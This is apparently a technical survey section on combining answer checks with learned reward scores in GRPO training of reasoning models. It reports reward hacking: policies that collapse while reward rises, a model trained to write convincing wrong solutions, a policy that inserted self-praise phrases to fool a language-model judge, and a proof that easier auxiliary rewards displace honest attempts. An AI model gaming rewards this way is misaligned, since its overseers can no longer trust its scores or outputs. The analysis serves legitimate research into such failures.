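R-AIRL's discriminator can output a probability D at every token, which the method converts to the reward log D − log(1 − D). The reward is 0 when D is 0.5, +2.20 when D is 0.9 and −2.20 when D is 0.1. Fanconi and colleagues compared three versions. The dense version trains and uses the score at every token, the interval version at every fifteenth token, and the sparse version only at the last token. In the interval and sparse versions, each unscored token takes the value of the next scored token.

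The method then averages the token rewards over the response and computes a single GRPO advantage from the average. Every token in a rollout therefore gets the same advantage, even in the dense version, and the policy gets no extra information about which step went wrong. The versions differ only in how they score the response. If D is 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 at the four successive tokens of a response, the dense score is the mean of 0, 0, 0.41 and 2.20, or 0.65. The sparse score would be 2.20 if that version's discriminator also gave 0.9 at the end. The dense score includes judgements made before most of the reasoning was visible.

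Across three models and three datasets, the sparse version did best of the three versions in seven of the nine settings, and the interval and dense versions were each best in one. The table gives their accuracy on GSM8K, along with that of two alternatives, supervised fine-tuning to reproduce the expert rationales and GRPO with an ordinary answer check.

| Model | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Fine-tuning | Answer check |
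|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 70.1 | 89.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 76.6 | 91.6 |

Fanconi and colleagues attribute the dense version's instability to the discriminator's errors on individual tokens, which make the policy's reward noisier. The size of the effect is uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B lost 47 points and Qwen3-4B lost less than one, and the published confidence intervals come from resampling test questions, so they omit variation between training runs. The answer check's advantage was more consistent, since it beat every version of R-AIRL in all nine settings.

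The dense score carried information about individual steps. The experimenters took correct solutions, altered one operator or number, left the final answer unchanged, and looked for the sharpest drop in the score. For Qwen2.5-7B, this drop came within one token of the error in 47.6% of cases, against 11.4% by chance. Using the same score to choose among 16 finished responses raised accuracy from 38.4% to 55.7%. So a score that had trained a bad policy could still find errors and rank that policy's responses. However, the error test was favourable because the discriminator had trained on the same kinds of alteration.

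Discriminators also cause problems once the policy becomes good. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) found that training was unstable when a critic labelled single answers as expert or policy. If the policy's answers are as good as the expert's, the critic can only guess, so equally good rollouts get 0 or 1 at random and GRPO updates the policy on those random differences. They instead show the critic both answers to a question and let it declare a tie, which earns the policy an intermediate reward such as 0.6. If every rollout ties, the rewards are equal and the policy doesn't change.

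This method reached 41.3% accuracy with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy was 38.6% without the tie option, 36.9% without the paired comparison, and 50.9% when an answer check replaced the critic. The critic compares only the answers and does not receive the hidden reasoning, so its score does not directly measure rationale quality. By contrast, the discriminator in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* scores slices of the rationale itself.

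### How well a score tracks correct answers

A score used in GRPO needs to rank responses correctly within a group. Tao and colleagues tested this for AceMath-7B-RM, the reward model from their comparison of checkers. They took the rollouts from one step of a training run on problems with easily checked answers, and computed the AUROC within each group that contained both correct and wrong responses. A group with four of each has 16 pairs of one correct and one wrong response, and scoring the correct response higher in 15 of them gives an AUROC of 0.94.

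The median AUROC across groups was 0.92 and the mean was 0.79. The AUROC was at least 0.9 in 56.8% of groups, but between 0.4 and 0.6, close to chance, in 13.7%. The mean is lower than the median because the reward model ranked responses badly in some groups. Training on the score alone would still produce full-sized updates from these groups.

AUROC does not cover the two cases in which s matters most to a composite reward. It is undefined for a saturated group, which has no correct-wrong pairs to compare, and it does not measure how the reward model orders two correct responses, such as A and B in the fraction example. A perfect AUROC would show only that s ranks correct responses above wrong ones, which m already does.

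### Training on the score alone

Tao and colleagues also trained policies on four sets of problems using AceMath-7B-RM's score with no answer check, and measured accuracy on MATH500. When the training problems had hard-to-check answers, the average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps and passed 40 by step 150. Accuracy fell from about 75% at step 50 to under 20% at step 100 and practically zero at step 150. With a mixture of easy- and hard-to-check problems, accuracy reached about 80% at step 100 but was near zero at step 150, while the reward kept rising.

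On problems with easily checked answers, the reward grew more slowly and accuracy settled at about 80%. Accuracy on DAPO, a second easily checked set, stayed between 75% and 78%. The same reward model worked as a training signal on some problems and failed completely on others, probably because it was trained on problems with checkable answers and had to extrapolate to the other kind. The collapsed policy's scores were also far outside the usual range. Its average reward had climbed above 40, while the thresholds that Tao and colleagues tried when using the reward model as a checker ran from 1 to 7.

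In the main comparison, reward-model-only training on hard-to-check problems scored 79.6% on MATH500. That score presumably comes from a checkpoint before any collapse, but a developer watching only the reward would have had no reason to stop training at that point.

### Wrong solutions with high scores

A policy that trains on s searches for text that scores well, and some of that text may be wrong. Di and colleagues ran this search on purpose. They trained a model to write convincing solutions with incorrect answers, using a composite reward with the answer check reversed:

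- 1 + λr·s + λc·c for a wrong answer in the right format
- λc·c for a correct answer in the right format
- −1 for a response in the wrong format

Here, s is the reward model's score, c is the prompted judge's rating, and λr and λc are their weights. The reward model's output was limited to between −3.5 and 3.5, rounded to the nearest of eleven values and rescaled to run from 0 to 1 before use.

In one example, the resulting model's convincing wrong solution scored +3.34, while a correct solution to the same problem scored +3.21 and an ordinary wrong solution scored −3.13. After rounding and rescaling, the convincing wrong solution would get 1.00 and the correct one 0.93. Across the samples, Di and colleagues measured how far, on average, the scores of wrong solutions would have to shift to match the distribution for correct ones. The distance was 3.70 for ordinary wrong solutions and 1.12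 for convincing ones.

The two groups also contained different kinds of mistakes, according to a language model that classified them. Ordinary wrong solutions mostly had logical errors, while the convincing ones mostly relied on a false fact, a misstated theorem or a wrong definition in an otherwise coherent argument. This suggests that the reward model was better at detecting faulty logic than false premises.

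The experiment shows that many convincing wrong solutions exist and that reinforcement learning can find them, even when the reward model orders almost all of its own pairs correctly. It does not estimate how often a wrong solution scores well by accident, because the training aimed for high scores. Ordinary wrong solutions mostly scored below zero.

Di and colleagues then used the convincing wrong solutions as rejected examples in preference training for other models. Average scores on seven benchmarks rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points over models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Using ordinary wrong solutions instead lowered the average for all three models, by up to 3.9 points. The gains are small, but they fit the idea that a model learns more from errors that are hard to distinguish from correct work.

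### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can also prefer the better response without noticing what makes it better. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this by asking 19 language models to compare pairs of responses and list their reasons. Human experts had explained their own preferences for the same pairs, and GPT-5 had split these explanations into separate points. A model's "rationale consistency" is the average share of the human points that its reasons match, where each reason can match at most one point.

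One prompt asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. The human annotators preferred response B because response A left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, though they also noted that B omitted a required idea. OpenAI's o3 chose B and matched three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini also chose B but matched none of them. Its reasons were B's emoji, clear labels and a heading that mentioned the limit. Across the whole test, the two models picked the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

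The best models matched only about 40% of the human points. Some of the shortfall may come from valid reasons that the annotators never wrote down, and a model's stated reasons may differ from what determined its verdict. Comparing models with similar accuracy is more informative than the absolute match rate.

Training a judge model only on whether its verdicts were correct made its reasons worse. Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge with 1 for agreeing with the human preference and 0 otherwise, which is equivalent to an exact-match answer check. The judge's rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1% on general tasks and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%.

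Another judge was trained on the verdict reward multiplied by a score for how well its reasons matched the human ones. During training, it learned to pick the preferred response about as well as the judge trained on verdicts alone, and its rationale consistency on general tasks rose to 37.2%. Each judge then supplied the reward for training a further model. The model trained with the reasons-and-verdicts judge scored 69.1 on creative writing, against 62.0 for the model trained with the verdict-only judge. Rewarding only the reasons failed in a different way, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

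## Adding the two rewards with fixed weights

The simplest composite reward multiplies the answer check and the learned score by fixed weights and adds the results:

R = λ1·m + λ2·s

Only the ratio of the weights matters in GRPO. Doubling both weights doubles every reward and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same.

Suppose the first two of four rollouts pass the answer check, and the learned scores are 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. With both weights at 1, the mean reward is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 0.65.

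| Rollout | m | s | R | Advantage from R | Advantage from m alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, high score | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | +1.23 | +1.00 |
| Right, middling score | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.61 | +1.00 |
| Wrong, high score | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.46 | −1.00 |
| Wrong, low score | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.38 | −1.00 |

Both correct rollouts still score higher than both incorrect ones, and the sum also separates rollouts that the exact-match reward m leaves tied. The correct rollout with the higher plausibility score gets twice the advantage of the other correct one, and the incorrect rollout with the higher plausibility score gets a third of the other incorrect one's penalty.

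A wrong rollout outranks a right one when its lead in s is worth more than the answer check:

λ2(s_wrong − s_right) > λ1

The largest such lead in the example is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so λ2 would have to be more than 3.3 times λ1. With λ1 = 1 and λ2 = 4, the rewards become 4.6, 3.0, 3.2 and 0.8. The wrong rollout with the high score now gets an advantage of +0.22, and the correct one with a middling score gets +0.07.

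If the plausibility score s always lies between 0 and 1, a wrong rollout's s can exceed a right rollout's by at most 1. Keeping λ2 below λ1 then guarantees that every right rollout ranks above every wrong one. Equal weights allow a tie, but only when the wrong rollout scores 1 and the right one scores 0. This guarantee doesn't hold if the reward model's scores have no fixed range. For example, with equal weights, a wrong rollout with s = 3 would receive a higher total reward than a right one with s = 1.

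### Where the safeguard fails

The guarantee does nothing in a saturated group. All the rollouts there have the same m, so subtracting the group mean removes λ1·m entirely, and the advantage becomes

Aᵢ = λ2(sᵢ − mean of s) / (λ2 × sd of s) = (sᵢ − mean of s) / sd of s

The weight λ2 cancels, leaving the advantages that s alone would give. Four wrong rollouts with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 get advantages of ±1.34 and ±0.45 whether λ2 is 1 or 0.01. Lowering λ2 therefore reduces the learned score's influence only in groups with both right and wrong answers. In Koyluoglu's test of an untrained model, 51.4% of prompts gave saturated groups, so λ2 would have made no difference for that model on about half the prompts. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, so its updates in saturated groups shrink in proportion to λ2.

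A wrong rollout can also gain from training without outranking a right one, because GRPO reinforces anything above the group mean. If p is the share of right rollouts in the group, a wrong rollout has a positive advantage when

λ2(s − mean of s) > λ1·p

Suppose a group of four rollouts has one right answer, which scores 0.5 for plausibility, and three wrong ones, which score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. With equal weights, their advantages are +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, so training makes the first wrong rollout more probable even though it ranks below the right one. A wrong rollout gets a positive advantage when its score exceeds the group's average score by more than the fraction of rollouts that are right. That threshold is lowest on hard prompts, and is only 0.125 when one rollout in eight is right. Reinforcing a wrong rollout is useful if it contains good reasoning and a late error, and harmful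 if it scored well only because it was polished.

Even when every right answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one, a policy can raise its average reward by guessing. Suppose it can either work through its problems, getting 30% right with a plausibility score of s = 0.5, or write polished guesses, getting 5% right with s = 0.95. With both weights set to 1, the average reward is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 for working through the problems and 0.05 + 0.95 = 1.0 for guessing. If polish is easier to learn than mathematics, the policy will also tend to learn it first.

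In this example, careful attempts earn a higher average reward than guesses once λ2 falls below 0.56·λ1, because their accuracy is 0.25 higher and their plausibility score is 0.45 lower. Other pairs of strategies have other break-even points, so no single ratio is safe for all of them. Saturation also weakens the protection that a small λ2 gives. In a group of four careful attempts and four guesses, all eight answers are wrong about 20% of the time. The guesses then get +1 and the careful attempts get −1, however small λ2 is.

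### Stated weights and effective weights

How much each signal affects the update depends on its spread as well as its weight. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when GRPO adds raw rewards, each one counts in proportion to its standard deviation within the group. In the first example above, the standard deviation is 0.5 for m and 0.27 for s, so m has about 1.8 times the influence of s although both weights are 1. This ratio changes from prompt to prompt as the spreads change.

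An alternative, GDPO, standardises each reward separately before adding them. Both rewards then have equal influence in every group where they vary, but small differences in the plausibility score s can outweigh correctness. For example, if two correct rollouts score 0.47 and 0.50 and two wrong ones score 0.53 and 0.50, the wrong rollout at 0.53 gets a higher total than the correct one at 0.47.

| Rollout | Standardised m | Standardised s | Total |
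|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 0.47 | +1.00 | −1.41 | −0.41 |
| Right, 0.50 | +1.00 | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| Wrong, 0.53 | −1.00 | +1.41 | +0.41 |
| Wrong, 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

After separate standardisation, a wrong rollout outranks a right one because its plausibility score is 0.06 higher. If the raw rewards were added with equal weights, the right rollout would lead by 0.94. Separate standardisation therefore removes the guarantee that right rollouts rank above wrong ones, which a bounded score and a sensible weight ratio provide.

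Bai and colleagues argue that it can also let a single extreme rollout dominate the update and count the same information twice when rewards are correlated. Their method compresses large gaps between neighbouring scores, then adjusts for the correlation between rewards. They measure the information left after adding two rewards with correlation ρ as 1/(1 + |ρ|). In the first example, the correlation between m and s is 0.37, so the measure is 0.73. If m and s were perfectly correlated, the measure would be 0.5, and adding s would amount to adding a second copy of the answer check.

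With only two rewards, the correction for correlation has little effect on the choice between rollouts. If both rewards have the same variance, it amounts to dividing their sum by √(1 + ρ), which changes how much the whole group counts in the update but not the order of its rollouts.

### The Generative Adversarial Reasoner

Liu and colleagues used the weighted sum with λ1 = λ2 = 1 in the Generative Adversarial Reasoner (GAR). Their plausibility score lies between 0 and 1, so a rollout with a wrong answer can at best equal the total reward of one with a right answer.

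In their main setup, the policy is a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's solutions, and the discriminator is a 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same kind. A program splits each rationale at line breaks and at cue words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", then merges neighbouring pieces until a new line of thought begins or the slice reaches 320 tokens. For each slice, the discriminator writes a brief analysis, labels the reasoning as sound with a yes or no, and then explains the verdict. The share of slices labelled yes is s.

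Judging every slice slows training. Training took 16 hours with the answer check alone and 43 hours when the discriminator also judged each slice with no token limit. Limiting the discriminator to 128 tokens per slice reduced this to 19 hours without lowering accuracy. The limit keeps the verdict but cuts off most of the explanation.

Before the reinforcement learning began, the experimenters fine-tuned the discriminator on slices of DeepSeek-R1's solutions that OpenAI's o4-mini had labelled as sound or unsound, with equal numbers of each. They then trained the discriminator and the policy together for 400 steps. The discriminator has a composite reward of its own:

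discriminator's reward = λ3·R_d + λ4·R_a, with λ3 = 1 and λ4 = 0.5

The discriminative reward, R_d, comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one model learns to produce convincing samples and another learns to detect them. R_d is the average of log D over reference slices plus the average of log(1 − D) over the policy's slices, where D is the estimated probability that a slice comes from the reference solutions. A discriminator that always outputs 0.5 scores −1.39. One that outputs 0.8 for reference slices and 0.3 for policy slices scores log 0.8 + log 0.7 = −0.58, and a perfect one approaches 0.

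The alignment reward, R_a, is the share of slice verdicts that agree with the answer check. If a rationale has five slices and the discriminator approves four, R_a is 0.8 when the final answer is right and 0.2 when it is wrong.

The two rewards push s towards different targets, neither of which is the validity of the steps. A discriminator that maximised R_a alone would approve every slice of a rollout with a correct answer and reject every slice of a rollout with a wrong one. Then s would equal m, the policy's reward would be 2m, and the advantages would be the same as from the answer check alone. A discriminator that maximised R_d alone would give a low score to any slice it could recognise as the policy's, even if the reasoning were sound. Only the fine-tuning on o4-mini's labels directly trains the discriminator to judge soundness. Because joint training keeps updating the discriminator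 on the policy's current output, a trick that earns high scores early on may stop working.

Averaging the verdicts also rewards padding. A rationale with one bad slice in five scores 0.8, and adding five sound but trivial slices raises the score to 0.9. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that averaging weakens the signal about which slice was bad.

### What the ablation attributes to each part

The main results compare GAR with the policy before any reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME (AIME24) rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, and from 43.7% to 53.7% in a version that used 8-billion-parameter Llama models for both roles. Gains were small where the policy was already strong, such as from 94.3% to 94.8% on MATH500. The answer check alone would have produced some of these gains, and the ablation on the two AIME sets shows how much.

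| Training of the 7-billion-parameter policy | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Answer check only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| Answer check + fixed ordinary critic | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| Answer check + fixed discriminator, tuned on slices | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| Answer check + discriminator trained with R_a | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| Answer check + discriminator trained with R_d | 60.2 | 43.3 |
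| Answer check + discriminator trained with both | 61.3 | 44.3 |

Adding a score from an ordinary language model barely changed the results, raising AIME24 by 0.4 points and lowering AIME25 by 0.3. Tuning the same model to judge slices added 1.9 points on AIME24, and joint training with both rewards added another 2.7. In total, the full design scored 5.0 points higher than the answer check alone on AIME24 and 3.6 points higher on AIME25.

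AIME24 has only 30 problems, so five points is one and a half problems. The main results average three training runs with ten evaluations each, which reduces the noise, but Liu and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied. Each row improves on the one above it in both columns, except for a small drop on AIME25 with the ordinary critic, and this pattern is better evidence than the difference between any two rows.

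Slice length mattered as much as joint training. Accuracy on AIME24 was 57.4% with slices of 160 tokens, between 61.0% and 61.5% with 320 to 800 tokens, and 56.5% with 1,120. The experimenters explain that very short slices rarely contain a visible error, while very long ones almost always do. In both cases the verdicts are nearly uniform, so s no longer distinguishes between rollouts. With the longest slices, the composite did about as well as the answer check alone, which is what the formula implies when the score hardly varies within mixed groups.

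How the program cuts the slices had a smaller effect. Fixed-length windows, which can split a step, gave 58.7%. Having a language model choose the boundaries gave 61.6% but took 35 hours instead of 19.

One GAR run removed the answer reward. The policy generated only three slices per problem, and the discriminator's scores for those slices were the only reward. Accuracy on AIME24 reached 57.7%, compared with 56.3% for ordinary training on the answer check, and training took 6 hours instead of 16. When Tao and colleagues trained policies on a reward model alone, the policies sometimes collapsed completely. GAR's run may have done better because of differences such as its bounded score, tuned discriminator and very short rollouts. The run also doesn't isolate the contribution of m to the full design, because it both removed the answer reward and shortened the rollouts.

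### What the GAR experiments leave unmeasured

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* does not vary λ1 and λ2 in its main text or appendix. All the results come from equal weights, so they don't show how sensitive the method is to the ratio or whether a smaller λ2 would do better. The coding experiments also gave equal weight to a test-case reward, a format reward and the discriminator's score. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 37.4% to 43.6%, but there was no run with the test-case reward alone, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the learned score.

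The experiments also don't include independent grading of the rationales. Liu and colleagues say GAR improves reasoning quality, but their evidence is final-answer accuracy and a selection of the discriminator's verdicts. Testing the claim would require people or a separate model to grade the reasoning steps of both the GAR policy and the policy trained on the answer check alone.

The only human evaluation measured how closely the policy's reasoning resembled that of Google's Gemini. The experimenters trained a discriminator to tell Gemini's reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's, then used it to train the policy on three-slice rollouts. Ten students compared 200 of the policy's slices with Gemini slices and tried to pick out Gemini's. They chose correctly 82.3% of the time before the policy's training and 55.9% after it, where guessing would give 50%. The policy never saw Gemini's reasoning, so it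 learned the style only through the discriminator's score. This is strong evidence that such a score can transfer a style, but it doesn't show whether the imitated reasoning was any more valid.

Some of the published verdicts are doubtful. In one, the policy finds that the minimum of an expression is 15, and the discriminator approves the reasoning as rigorous and accurate. The discriminator's explanation gives the expression as √(x² + 144) + √((15 − x)² + 81). The first root is at least 12 and the second is at least 9, so the sum is at least 21. Either the discriminator misstated the problem or it approved a wrong result.

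Another slice claims that every odd number and every multiple of 4 is a difference of two positive squares. The discriminator correctly rejects it because 4 is an exception. But its analysis wrongly accepts the claim about odd numbers, although 1 is an exception for the same reason.

### Plain sums with a fixed reward model

Tao and colleagues tested weighted sums as a baseline for their own design, which confines the learned score to narrow ranges. They combined a rule-based answer check with AceMath-7B-RM, the reward model from their earlier comparisons, and gave the check a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The table compares these runs with runs that used each signal alone. All runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base and trained on problems with easily checked answers.

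| Reward | Average of four easily checked benchmarks | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Sum, weight of check 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Sum, weight of check 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Sum, weight of check 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Answer check alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |

The last column appears to contain scores for HardVerify-Math alone. The original table of sums labels it only "hard-to-verify", a category that elsewhere covers two benchmarks. But it lists 73.2 for the design that Tao and colleagues propose, which matches that design's HardVerify-Math score in the main results. The design's average over both benchmarks is 66.3. Comparing the sums with the answer check's two-benchmark average of 57.1 would wrongly suggest that the sums gained three or four points.

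On the matching figures, the best sum beat the answer check by 0.4 points on both measures, and the other sums did slightly or moderately worse. HardVerify-Math has 250 problems, so 0.4 points there is one problem. The results also show no clear trend across weights. The sum that gives the answer check a weight of 0.9 is the closest to using the check alone, but it did worst on the easily checked benchmarks. Variation between runs may explain this. Saturated groups may also contribute, because the learned score has its full effect in them even with a weight of 0.1.

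Tao and colleagues conclude that blending the two rewards in this way disrupts training. But training did not collapse with any of the three weighted sums, so their final scores support only the weaker conclusion that blending gave no useful improvement over the answer check alone.

The scale of the reward model's scores probably matters too. The description suggests that the experimenters added these scores without restricting their range. In that case, a wrong response outranked a right one whenever its score was higher by more than 0.11 with a check weight of 0.1, 1 with a weight of 0.5, or 9 with a weight of 0.9. The scores span several points, so only the 0.9 weight made such reversals rare.

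These results agree with the GAR ablation more closely than the headline figures suggest. In both cases, adding a ready-made model's score to the answer check barely changed accuracy. GAR improved on the answer check alone only with a scorer tuned for the task, and improved further when the scorer trained alongside the policy. The two studies used different policies, data and scorers, so the comparison cannot show that scorer training is the deciding factor, but it suggests that adjusting λ1 and λ2 will not make an uninformative score useful.

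A small change to the sum reduces the risk of reversals. *BaseReward* (2025), which introduces a reward model for tasks with images and text, tests a hybrid that gives 1 for an exact match and otherwise the sigmoid of the learned score. A wrong response's reward can then approach 1 but never exceed it. The hybrid improved results more than either the exact-match check or the reward model alone.

The hybrid can still reinforce wrong answers. If the scores in the first example are already on the 0-to-1 scale, the four rewards are 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.2, and the advantages are +0.76, +0.76, +0.15 and −1.68. The high-scoring wrong rollout gets a positive advantage, whereas the ordinary sum penalised it. A convincing wrong solution like the one that Di and colleagues' reward model scored at +3.34 would earn a reward of 0.97. The hybrid also gives no update from a group in which every answer is right,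 so it cannot favour a sound derivation over one that reached the right answer by luck.

### What developers report

Developers of large models have mostly avoided adding a learned score for the rationale to the answer check on mathematics problems. DeepSeek's choice for R1 in early 2025 is the best-known example. R1-Zero's accuracy and format rewards were both rules and had equal weights. The formula for R1's final stage looks like a composite of learned and rule-based rewards:

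reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

But the first two terms apply to different prompts, with rules scoring reasoning prompts and reward models scoring general ones. The only term added to both was the share of words in the target language, which a program can count. Even on general prompts, the helpfulness reward model assessed only the final summary shown to the user, not the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* also illustrates the risk with a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, declined.

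Later reports describe a similar separation. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) divides reinforcement learning into tasks with verifiable rewards and tasks without them. Rule-based checkers score logic, code and instruction following, while a model-based verifier scores science and mathematics. For open-ended tasks, a reward model estimates the probability that each response would beat a fixed reference response. On mathematics problems, the learned verifier therefore replaces the exact-match rule rather than adding a second reward.

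Meituan trained its LongCat-Flash model on four kinds of task in a single run, each with its own set of rewards. According to Bai and colleagues, mathematics prompts used an answer reward, coding prompts used a code reward, and both used a length reward. Only instruction-following and writing prompts used learned scores. For both, a language model judged each response against a list of criteria, and a response that failed any essential criterion received zero for that part of the reward. Writing prompts also used a reward model trained on preferences. The company reports that its method of combining rewards improved instruction following and writing, while reasoning and coding remained broadly competitive.

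DeepSeek went further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and separated the training runs themselves. It trained more than ten expert models for different domains, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then taught a single model to imitate them. The final model writes its own responses, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the experts:

loss = Σ wᵢ · KL(final model ‖ expert i)

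KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and wᵢ is the weight of expert i. DeepSeek chose this approach partly to avoid the performance loss that often comes from mixing tasks in one reinforcement learning run. The method still uses weights, but they balance finished experts, and no rollout needs a reward that combines signals from several domains.

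*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives the clearest description of a weighted sum, though its language models serve a different purpose. They simulate the environments in which AI agents work. Given an agent's action, such as a terminal command, the model predicts what the environment would return. A language-model judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and the developers multiply the mean rating by 5. Some of the data also come with a program that checks the prediction and returns 0 or 25. The developers add the two scores, giving the judge's score nine times the weight of the program's.

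This ratio gives the learned score most of the influence. A correct prediction with a mean rating of 3.5 receives 0.9 × 17.5 + 0.1 × 25 = 18.25, while an incorrect one with a mean rating of 4.2 receives 0.9 × 21 = 18.9. An incorrect prediction receives a higher reward than a correct one if its mean rating is more than 0.56 points higher. The program's result can change the reward by only 2.5 points, while the judge's ratings can change it by 18, although the developers call the program's result an anchor against reward hacking.

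The policy learned to hack the reward by inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. Besides using the rule-based check, the developers told the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was fully determined, so that self-praise there earned nothing. They also gave the judge only the extracted prediction, without the policy's reasoning, so the learned score in this composite does not directly supervise the reasoning.

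The same developers tried a reward based only on plausibility, in which a judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. Training barely converged. When a prediction was identical or nearly identical to the real output, the judge had no basis for telling them apart and often rejected good predictions. Cai and colleagues had the same problem with a critic that labelled single answers as expert or policy. Rating five separate qualities and adding the rule-based check made training stable.

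## How the easier reward can take over the sum

When a policy trains on a sum of two rewards, it can raise the total by improving only the part that is easier to earn. For example, it may gain more from polishing its guesses than from working through problems. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) proved that this happens from any starting point in a simple model, then reproduced it in language models.

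They combine a primary reward, such as the answer check, with an easier auxiliary reward, such as a bonus for short responses. Each reward is either 0 or 1. They call it multi-reward hacking when the combined reward rises while performance on the real goal falls, even though each reward alone may measure something useful.

### Three kinds of attempt

The model reduces the policy to a choice among three actions on one prompt. The null action earns no reward. The auxiliary-favouring action always earns the auxiliary reward, just as a bare guess always earns a brevity bonus. The primary-favouring action is a real attempt to solve the problem. The table gives the probability of each result.

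| Action | Both rewards | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Auxiliary-favouring (guess) | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Primary-favouring (work) | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

The compatibility, η, is the chance that a response earns both rewards. The primary success rate, ρ, is the chance that an honest attempt earns the primary reward when it does not earn both, so a low ρ means the problem is hard.

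With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.3 and a plain sum, a guess earns 2 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, for an expected reward of 1.10. An honest attempt earns 2 with probability 0.1, 1 with probability 0.27 and 0 otherwise, for an expected reward of 0.47. A policy that switches from honest attempts to guessing therefore more than doubles its expected reward, while its accuracy falls from 37% to 10%.

Whether the switch counts as hacking depends on the developer's real goal. If correctness is the only goal, the switch is hacking whenever ρ is above 0. If the developer values correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, it is hacking only when ρ is above 0.11. Below that, on harder problems, short guesses are the better outcome by the developer's standard.

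### Why symmetric rules favour the guess

A rule for combining two rewards is symmetric if swapping them leaves the result unchanged. The combined reward is f(1,0) when only the primary reward is earned, f(0,1) when only the auxiliary reward is earned, f(1,1) when both are, and f(0,0) when neither is. The theorem applies to any symmetric rule that gives more for one success than for none, so f(1,0) > f(0,0), and at least as much for two as for one, so f(1,1) ≥ f(1,0). If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO drives the probability of the auxiliary-favouring action to 1, whatever the policy's starting probabilities.

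The proof starts from the difference in expected reward. Both actions earn both rewards with probability η, so that part cancels. In the remaining cases a guess always earns one reward, while an honest attempt earns one only with probability ρ. Symmetry makes either reward worth the same, which leaves

gap = (1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0))

In the example this is 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63, the difference between 1.10 and 0.47.

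GRPO standardises rewards within a group, so a higher expected reward does not by itself guarantee a higher expected advantage. In the second step, Li and colleagues pair the results of the two actions so that the guess earns at least as much as the honest attempt in every pair. A rollout's advantage never falls when its own reward rises and the other rewards in the group stay fixed, so the guess has the higher expected advantage whatever mix of actions the policy currently uses.

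Honest attempts can still become more common at first, because the update to an action grows with the action's probability. A common action can therefore gain probability faster than a rare one with a larger advantage. In a simulation with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the policy began with 45% honest attempts and 5% guesses. The share of honest attempts rose early in training, so a developer who stopped the run then would have seen only improvement. Guesses later took over and reached 99% after about 10,000 updates. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the final policy scored about 0.19, while a policy of honest attempts would have scored 0.83.

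The theorem describes average updates on a single prompt, without sampling noise, over unlimited training. It gives the direction of training but not its speed. With η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, a policy that began with few guesses needed about a million updates to switch. The theorem also doesn't apply to rules that give no reward for auxiliary success alone, such as the minimum of the two rewards or a product like the one in the VARL method.

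### How large the primary weight must be

Unequal weights break the symmetry. If w_P and w_A are the weights of the primary and auxiliary rewards, an honest attempt has the higher expected reward when

w_P / w_A > 1/ρ

The compatibility η cancels out. For ρ = 0.3, the ratio of the weights must exceed 3.3 for an honest attempt to earn more on average than a guess. A guess still earns more with weights of 3 and 1 (1.30 against 1.21), but the honest attempt earns more with weights of 4 and 1 (1.58 against 1.40).

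This threshold is exact for Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues computed the thresholds for ordinary GRPO numerically, with groups of eight. The table shows the minimum ratio of the primary weight to the auxiliary weight.

| ρ | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, η = 0.1 | GRPO, η = 0, 85% honest attempts at the start | GRPO, η = 0, 60% guesses at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
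| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Just above 1 | Just above 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
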